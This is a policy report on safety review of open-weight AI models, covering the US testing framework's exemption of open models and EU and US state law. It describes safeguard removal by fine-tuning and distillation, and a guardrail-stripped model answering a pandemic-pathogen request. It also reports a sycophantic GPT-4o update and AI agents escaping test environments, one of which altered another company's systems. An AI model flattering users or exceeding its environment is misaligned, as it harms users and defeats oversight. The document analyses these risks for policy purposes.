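# Safety review of open-source and open-weight AI: why the rules differ and what evaluation can establish

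## What is published when an AI model is open, and what control is given up

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful output, and they then determine how it behaves. Many leading developers offer closed models, keeping the file on their own servers and letting people use the model only through an app or a programming interface (an API). Others release open-weight models by putting the file on a public website, where anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it.

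A government official reviewing the safety of an open-weight model has a different job from one reviewing a closed model. Once the weights are published, nobody, including the developer, controls who runs them or how people modify them. How much the official can find out beforehand depends on what else the developer published.

### Weights, code, data and licence

Besides the weights, a developer can publish or withhold code and training data. The code includes the programs that run the finished model and the programs that prepared the data and trained the model, and developers often release one without the other. The training data is the text, images and other material the model learned from. A licence sets the legal terms on which others may use what they download.

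Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, is a typical case. Its weights come to 1.56 terabytes, according to the blog Interconnected, and anyone with the large amount of computing power needed can run them without any contact with Moonshot. The licence notably requires a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before it resells the model as a cloud service. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classes Kimi as a model with downloadable weights, and contrasts it with models such as OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, which also come with their training data and code. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall somewhere between, since NVIDIA publishes much but not all of their data.

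Most public releases are not "open source", though people often use the term for all of these models. The developers hold back the training code and the data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. The usual standard is the *Open Source AI Definition*, version 1.0, published in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Kimi K3's licence alone would disqualify it,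 because large cloud companies have to ask permission to use the model.

Data information need not include all the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that developers must share the data they lawfully can and may describe the rest in detail. It argues that open-source AI could not otherwise exist in fields such as medicine, where privacy rules stop developers from passing records on. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the Initiative's definition of open-source AI terrible. He regards training data as a neural network's source code, so he thinks a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Initiative rejects the analogy and reports that its volunteers found the training and data-processing code more important than the data for modifying a system.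 But it grants that the data matters for studying a system, which is what a safety reviewer does. A reviewer who wants to know whether a developer really removed hazardous biology papers from the training set needs to search the data itself, because a description offers only the developer's word.

When the volunteers tried the definition on existing models, OLMo passed, and so did Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The Initiative does not treat these results as certifications. Compliance looks rare among newer releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the definition requires. Mozilla prints ten criteria beside this finding, but they belong to the older definition for software. Exceptions include a Swiss public consortium, which released a national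 model's weights, data and training code together.

The definition of "open source" contains no safety conditions, so the label, properly used, indicates how much a reviewer can inspect but not how dangerous the model is. A developer gives up control by releasing the weights, whether or not it also releases the data.

### Fine-tuning and the two kinds of safeguard

Developers train a model in stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company starts with a base model, trains it further on examples of ideal answers, then has it write responses, rates them, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Further training that changes how an existing model behaves is called fine-tuning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the company used a great deal of fine-tuning to turn Kimi K3 into a stronger model, Kimi K3.1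 Pro.

Anyone who holds the weights can do the same, usually for far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues give as the cost of developing a leading model. People fine-tune open models to handle minority languages, draft legal documents or take medical notes. The same method can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but through an API, where they can inspect the training examples and turn customers away.

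How much this matters depends on whether the protections are in the model or around it. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights. A familiar one is training the model to refuse certain requests, and another is leaving hazardous material out of the training data. For example, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the new model's weights. System-level safeguards surround the model and include input and output filters, monitoring for misuse and account bans.

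System-level safeguards are not dependable once a model's weights are published. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, and a company that hosts the model for its customers may well use it, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone running a private copy can trivially switch it off. Model-level safeguards do travel with the file, but people can train them away. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make removal laborious. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite evidence that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can wear down refusals by accident. A cleverly written prompt can get past a refusal in either an open or a closed model,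 but users of a closed model cannot access its weights.

### What the developer can no longer do

Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its own services in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on November 5 that the weights were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Until they were published, a period of up to two weeks, the model was in effect closed, and Moonshot had every control that the developer of a closed model has. It still has those controls over its own service, but not over downloaded copies.

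Monitoring is one of those controls. Requests to a closed model pass through servers that the developer or its partners run, so the developer can check who its customers are and look for patterns of abuse. It gets no such information from a downloaded copy. The developer cannot trace an incident to a user or count on watermarks in generated text or images, because whoever runs the model can remove them. Tse and colleagues make these points but also concede that closed providers see little of what customers ultimately do with the output.

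A developer can ban a user by refusing service, but someone who holds a copy of the model doesn't need the service. Against that person, the developer can only enforce the licence. Moonshot, for example, could sue a cloud company for reselling Kimi K3 without an agreement. But a lawsuit is only useful against a defendant who can be identified and found and who has something to lose, and the people a safety reviewer worries about most may not meet those conditions.

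An episode from April 2025 shows the value of being able to patch and withdraw a model. On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began sending out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and users did not have to do anything for either change.

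According to OpenAI, its automated evaluations before release had generally looked good and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user above all else, and it released the model. Testing missed the fault, but OpenAI was able to correct it after release because it still controlled the model.

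In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's control over this release with its control over the GPT-4o update. When they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall those copies. OpenAI had tested adversarially fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss for dangerous capabilities. But if a fault like the one in the April update had turned up in gpt-oss, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

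Asking people to stop using a flawed model can help. Hugging Face can also take the model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Removal does not affect copies that people have stored or uploaded elsewhere, and products built on the model keep its flaws until their makers choose to update. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision.

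The size of the largest models slows misuse a little. Few people can run a 1.56-terabyte model, let alone fine-tune it, and Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of frontier models would come mostly from well-resourced actors. This offers little protection, since they also note that a single group can modify a model and pass the result to everyone else.

 

If someone stole a closed model's weights, its developer would lose the same control that developers give up when they publish weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025.

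### What openness gives in return

The benefits come from the same loss of control. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model itself without the developer's consent. They can look for bugs and biases, and testers simulating attacks can use the tools a real attacker would use, which an API does not allow. Someone is more likely to find a serious flaw when more people look, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed.

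Some research requires access to a model's weights. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal activity to work out how it produces its output, often need this access. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Reproducing a model's training requires the data and code, so releasing the weights alone does little to help with that.

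Running a model locally matters most to people who handle confidential data or have no network connection. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Mozilla describes East African farmers who check their cassava plants for disease with a phone camera, using a model that runs on the phone without a network connection. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

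Open weights also lower the cost of entering the market, and customers are using open models. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, had open weights. The count covers only one service's traffic, and Mozilla advocates openness, but it suggests that open models have a substantial share of the market, even if the best closed models remain some months ahead.

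Defenders also benefit, because a security team can adapt an open model and run it on its own infrastructure to hunt for vulnerabilities or respond to a break-in, without depending on a handful of closed providers. Tse and colleagues list this among the benefits. Their framework is a joint product of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, which itself publishes open-weight models. But finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether data filtering can separate the two, so a developer that filters out hacking data may also make the model less useful to defenders.

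### What a reviewer has to ask

Whether openness is worth the loss of control depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk. A reviewer therefore has to assess what the model can do, as with a closed model, but if the assessment is wrong, the release can't be rolled back.

The reviewer also has to consider what other people can make from an open model. They may fine-tune it, remove its filters or build it into a larger system, and testing the published model does not establish how the resulting model or system will behave.

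An open model can pass through several parties in several countries before it causes harm, and Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be accountable once someone has modified it for a harmful purpose.

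## Deciding whether to review open models: the American exemption

The United States has a voluntary arrangement for testing the most capable AI models before their release. The White House left open-weight models out when it presented the arrangement to companies in August 2026. It gave no public reason, so the case for the exemption comes mostly from outside commentators. Most of their arguments apply to any government deciding whether to review an open model.

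### From the NTIA report to Executive Order 14409

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that called for a study of models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the study in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against thresholds and be ready to act. It assessed marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. Its advice implies testing open models, because the government could hardly know otherwise when one had crossed a threshold.

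President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For more than a year, the new administration put speed ahead of oversight. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. The companies also give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do.

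An executive order was meant to strengthen the basis for such testing. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that the administration rejected in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. A source told Axios that David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, got the period cut to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

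Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", in practice how well they can hack, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies and can help choose "trusted partners", who will get the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

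Under the same section, the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit to develop, publish or release a model. Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pressed for that clause. The order covers AI models in general and does not mention open weights. The exemption comes from the framework that officials wrote afterwards and could presumably revise without a new order.

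### What companies heard on August 4

The framework has not been published, and outsiders know about it from people briefed on the meetings where officials went through it with industry staff. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds Google, Meta and Nvidia, which makes both AI chips and open models.

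Several of these people said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses a national security risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that definition and found that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that three people familiar with the policy separately confirmed the exemption to POLITICO. The framework also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after release. That clause alone would still allow a review before release, but the definition excludes open models.

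During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit a version as close as possible to the one they planned to release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to customers but leaves the developer less time to act on them.

It is less clear who does the testing. Axios' sources expected various administration officials to take part, with no single office in charge. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are covered, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted. The public may also have trouble seeing the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect.

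Some coverage, including *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), describes the exemption as one for open models made by American companies. The reported scope also leaves out foreign open models. People cited in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, said that only closed, proprietary American models were covered. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. It relies on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. The administration has weighed other measures for Chinese models, including trade restrictions, but had not settled on any as of August.

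Models that start closed and open later are harder to classify. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from closed to open within about two weeks, and Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after keeping Muse Spark 1.1 closed. If an American developer first offered a highly capable model only through its own service, the model would seem to meet the definition until its weights were released. Nothing public settles whether the government would treat it as closed, or whether the developer could avoid review by announcing early that it planned to release the weights.

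### What has happened since August

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting they were considering adding open models to the review. Xinhua, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* cites a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

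There is no sign that the plan has become policy, but the framework's text is secret, so this is weak evidence either way. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. It was still unpublished on October 13, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an open question. It is unclear whether open models had come under the framework by early December 2026.

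*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, because publishing the benchmark might help developers train for the test or show attackers what to look for, but publishing the definition of "closed-source" would do neither.

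How much the exemption matters depends on how voluntary the scheme is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary in name only. The administration had already shown that it could compel developers to act. In June it used an export control order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the Congressional Research Service says the company had to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A closed developer that declines a review therefore has reason to worry about how the administration will respond. If the critics are right, the exemption spares open developers considerable government pressure as well as some paperwork.

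### One tested model, many versions in use

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, gives the fullest defence of the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). A closed developer controls a particular model, its safeguards and when customers get it, so reviewers have a well-defined system to examine. Once an open model is released, people fine-tune it, compress it to run on cheaper machines, connect it to tools and produce thousands of variants. Oktenli argues that a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days but still give users the impression of government approval.

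Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, takes the opposite view. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that the ordinary use of open models carries foreseeable risks, just as the ordinary use of closed ones does. Many businesses use an open model as the developer released it, so a test of the original covers the model they run.

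MacCarthy's examples are accidents with AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. A company running a cybersecurity test set it up wrongly, and Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Cybersecurity researchers reported that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site. Such accidents can happen even with a model's safeguards intact. MacCarthy reasonably asks why Muse Spark 1.2 should get a lighter review than its predecessor just because Meta intends to publish the weights. Oktenli's argument about variants doesn't answer that question.

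Oktenli is right that results go out of date, but some are more likely to than others. If a test finds that the original model can break into well-defended networks, that stays true after publication, because anyone with the hardware can still run the original. A finding that the model can't do so is less likely to last, since someone may fine-tune it or give it better tools. A reviewer can allow for some of these changes by testing modified versions before publication, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

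Closed models change too, and a review of the earlier GPT-4o would not have caught the fault in OpenAI's sycophantic update. But the developer of a closed model can submit each new version for testing, whereas most people who modify an open model never deal with the government.

Oktenli would rather test systems where they are deployed. He reasons that a file in a repository can do nothing by itself, while an agent with passwords, a browser and a live network connection can do damage. This is good advice for a hospital or a federal agency, and arguably better than relying on tests of the model alone. But it depends on someone presenting the system for inspection. A criminal running a modified copy on rented machines won't do that, so the government's chance to learn what such a person could do with the model is to test the model itself beforehand.

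### Safeguards and capabilities

Another common argument is that a safety review of an open model would achieve little, because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* gives this as one probable reason for the exemption.

MacCarthy grants that removing the safeguards sometimes takes only minutes. He cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy does not report whether the answer would have worked, so the example shows that the model had stopped refusing but not whether it could give real help.

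His reply is that closed models can be altered as well. Customers can fine-tune some of them until the safety training stops working, and competitors can use distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's outputs, to get much of the ability without the protections. Both happen, so the difference between open and closed models is one of degree, but it is large, and he understates it. Fine-tuning a closed model happens on the developer's own service, under its supervision. Distillation leaves the original model's safeguards in place and produces a separate model, which may be less capable. Neither gives an outsider a full copy of the original to work on unobserved.

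A better answer is that the argument conflates the claim that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless with the claim that reviewing its capabilities is pointless.

The first claim is partly true, because the value of a safeguard test depends on which users the reviewer is worried about. A test showing that a model refuses dangerous requests provides little evidence of what a determined misuser could get from it, since that person will remove the refusals. The test still matters for the much larger number of people who use the model unmodified. A school that installs an open tutor, for example, has good reason to care how the unmodified model responds to a distressed child.

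The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If a safeguard can be removed, the harm depends on what the model can do without it and on what defences exist in the outside world. Capability tests therefore matter more when safeguards are removable. They are also harder to do well, because refusals can hide an ability that someone will later uncover. This is a reason to test versions with the refusals removed, as CAISI already does with the closed models it receives.

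The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 measures a model's cyber capabilities more than whether it refuses to hack, so the argument that safeguards can be removed from open models barely applies to it. A model that can find and exploit serious software flaws can do so whether or not its weights are public.

The government evidently sees some use in testing open models, because CAISI has evaluated Chinese ones, including DeepSeek's, outside the framework. CAISI needs no agreement with the developer for this, since it can download the weights. But it can do so only once they are available to everyone else.

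### Whether a review could stop anything

A sceptic may accept all this and still doubt that a review would achieve much. Taking part is voluntary, the order forbids using it to create a licence, and no one can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says a US ban on a published model would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would keep downloading it.

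MacCarthy answers that governments can regulate the companies that host open models. Most people get these models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. He compares a ban to gun control, which has not disarmed every criminal but in his view has made the public much safer. Even if a dangerous model still circulated illegally, a ban would keep it away from ordinary firms. He concedes that services and users outside US jurisdiction are a real problem and looks to international cooperation to deal with it.

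The comparison with guns is limited because making a gun takes materials and work, whereas copying a file costs next to nothing. A few skilled people with one copy may be enough to cause the harm reviewers worry about most. Controls on hosts would work better against casual misuse than against an organised group, and they would need legal powers that the framework doesn't provide. Whether governments should use such powers is a separate decision from whether to test models.

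Testing an open model can be useful even if the government cannot block its release. The order does not let the government block closed models either, yet the administration evidently thought they were worth reviewing. A developer that learns its model is dangerously good at hacking can delay publication or keep the weights private. It can also change the model, as Moonshot reportedly did when it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it.

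Early access to open models could also help defenders. The order's trusted partners get a model early so they can use it to secure critical infrastructure. The developer of a closed model can hold back general access until the partners have finished, but publishing an open model gives it to attackers and defenders on the same day. A month's head start for power companies and hospitals would therefore seem at least as valuable for open models, perhaps more so, but the framework as reported offers it only for closed ones.

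Open models should also be reviewed before release because publication is irreversible, and the weeks before it are the last time anyone can act on a test result and affect every copy. But review doesn't help if the developer intends to publish regardless of the result, and a voluntary scheme cannot stop that developer. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that the order as a whole leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

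### Delay and Chinese competition

The remaining argument is about competition, and it may have mattered most. According to Tech Brew, the likelier motive was to encourage American companies to build open models that can compete with cheap Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said the administration was "extremely interested" in building up US open source and wanted the whole planet to prefer it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an advocate of open models, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the framework meetings. MacCarthy believes the exemption came partly from a campaign led by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

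Oktenli argues that China would gain from any policy that made American open models slower, more expensive or less predictable to release. A Chinese company can ignore the framework, so any delay would slow its American rivals. Oktenli also argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small developers.

The order allows the government up to 30 days for a review, and only for models above a high threshold. POLITICO's reporters noted in August that open models did not yet match the most advanced capabilities of the top American ones. If so, most open developers would never face a review, and including them would impose little burden and achieve little. That would change when an American company prepared to publish a model that reached the threshold. A month's delay might then matter commercially, but the danger from the model would also be greatest. Oktenli's argument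 is stronger against a mandatory scheme with a low threshold, which he fears a voluntary one could become.

The exemption may not help American open developers overall. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports concern among smaller and open-source labs that the framework could entrench closed models as the "government-approved" choice. Oktenli has a different worry, that a test would give open models an approval they didn't deserve. PYMNTS, which covers the payments business, thought the gap between closed and open models had started to matter to banks and merchants choosing between AI suppliers.

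It is also unclear whether the exemption hurts China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out to Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese companies. Neither offered figures, and a short voluntary review of American models seems unlikely to shift the market much either way.

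MacCarthy would remove the competitive imbalance between American and Chinese developers by requiring any model sold in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules. He thinks this would also give Washington leverage in its AI safety talks with Beijing, which were due to begin in September. But the executive order does not authorise a mandatory scheme, so Congress would probably have to create one.

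## Working out which laws apply to an open model

The American review framework is voluntary and leaves open models out, but the developer of an open model may still have binding duties under the European Union's AI Act, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, or China's rules on generative AI services. Which of these apply depends on who made the model available, where and under what licence, how much compute was used to train it, and how much revenue the developer has. The licence matters mainly in Europe, and revenue is a test for coverage only in the American states.

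### Who made the model available, and where

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to common cases. If a developer uploads its model to a repository run by another company, the provider is the developer, not the repository. If a consortium has several laboratories build a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider. Someone who modifies a published model rarely becomes the provider of the modified version, but can if the retraining is very heavy.

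The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it intends to follow its guidelines.

The EU AI Act applies to model providers wherever they are based. A company puts a model on the EU market when it first offers the model there, including as a public download. A developer can stay outside the Act by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. An official therefore has to check the distribution terms as well as the developer's address.

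The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models that can do many different tasks. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute its training used. The leading open models clearly qualify.

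### What an open licence changes in Europe

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give documentation to companies that build on the model. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from both documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

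The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models contribute to research and growth, and that a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already been fairly transparent. Publishing these reveals little about the training data or copyright compliance, so the duties covering those two subjects still apply.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can require credit to the original developer, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms. The European Commission gives several examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

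- limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes
- forbidding redistribution
- requiring an extra licence once a product passes a certain number of users
- requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Kimi K3's licence appears to fail the last of these because of its terms for large cloud resellers. If so, Moonshot would have to provide the full documentation for Kimi K3 in Europe, even though anyone can download the weights.

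Unlike the Open Source Initiative's definition, the European test does not require the training code or detailed information about the data. It also allows some safety restrictions that the Initiative's definition does not. A licence can forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out particular groups.

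The developer also can't charge for the model, and the Commission interprets this broadly. Offering the model free for academic use but not for commercial use counts as charging, and so does offering it only on the developer's own website alongside paid advertisements. The developer can sell optional services as long as the model remains free to use without them.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

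The exemption does not apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines these as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or which the Commission judges to have an equivalent impact. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

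The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. It must also meet the three duties from which openness had exempted it.

The exemption has this limit because published weights can replace some paperwork about what a model is, but they don't show that anyone has tested it for dangerous capabilities or acted on the results. The Act also defines systemic risk partly by its ability to spread widely through the products built on a model. Open models spread very easily this way, so openness would be a weak reason for lighter safety duties.

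A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will reach it. Since companies plan their compute before training, this can mean notifying before training has begun. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. In the Commission's view, a model with good mitigations still poses systemic risks, and the provider can count the mitigations only towards its duty to reduce those risks. A developer of an open model therefore cannot avoid the classification by training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

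### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into specific steps. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. The copyright chapter applies to both open and closed models. The transparency chapter follows the Act's exemption, so it does not apply to a qualifying open-source model below the systemic-risk level.

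The chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They set measurable limits on acceptable risk in advance, test the model against them, and release it only if every risk is acceptable. They send a report justifying the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Independent evaluators must take part unless the signatory cannot find a qualified one or can show that the model is similarly safe to one already assessed under the Code.

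The way a company releases a model affects what it has to do, although open models don't get a separate set of rules. Under the Code, signatories' safeguards should be robust enough, given the release strategy, against attacks such as malicious fine-tuning. This is much harder to achieve when anyone can retrain the weights, so the hardest work for an open release comes before publication. The requirement to protect weights from theft is lighter for open models, because it ends when signatories publish or delete the weights.

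Several important open developers have not signed the Code. Meta had declined as of January 2026, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025. These companies still have to comply with the Act. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

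### What the Commission can enforce

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which gives DeepSeek extra time for R1.

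These powers work differently on open models. The law firm Sorainen reports that the Commission adopted detailed rules in July 2026 for evaluating models, including through APIs. With an open model, the Commission can download the weights but not the training logs, the data or the developer's internal test results, so its power to demand information matters more. An order to stop distributing the weights does not affect existing copies, so the power to withdraw a model matters less.

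Enforcement is at an early stage. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from the same month that urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, withdrawals and fines. The letter also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, including how much compute they used, and called for the capacity to check those reports.

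That capacity looks limited. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Officials elsewhere should not assume that the Commission has tested an open model just because it is lawfully available in Europe.

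### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

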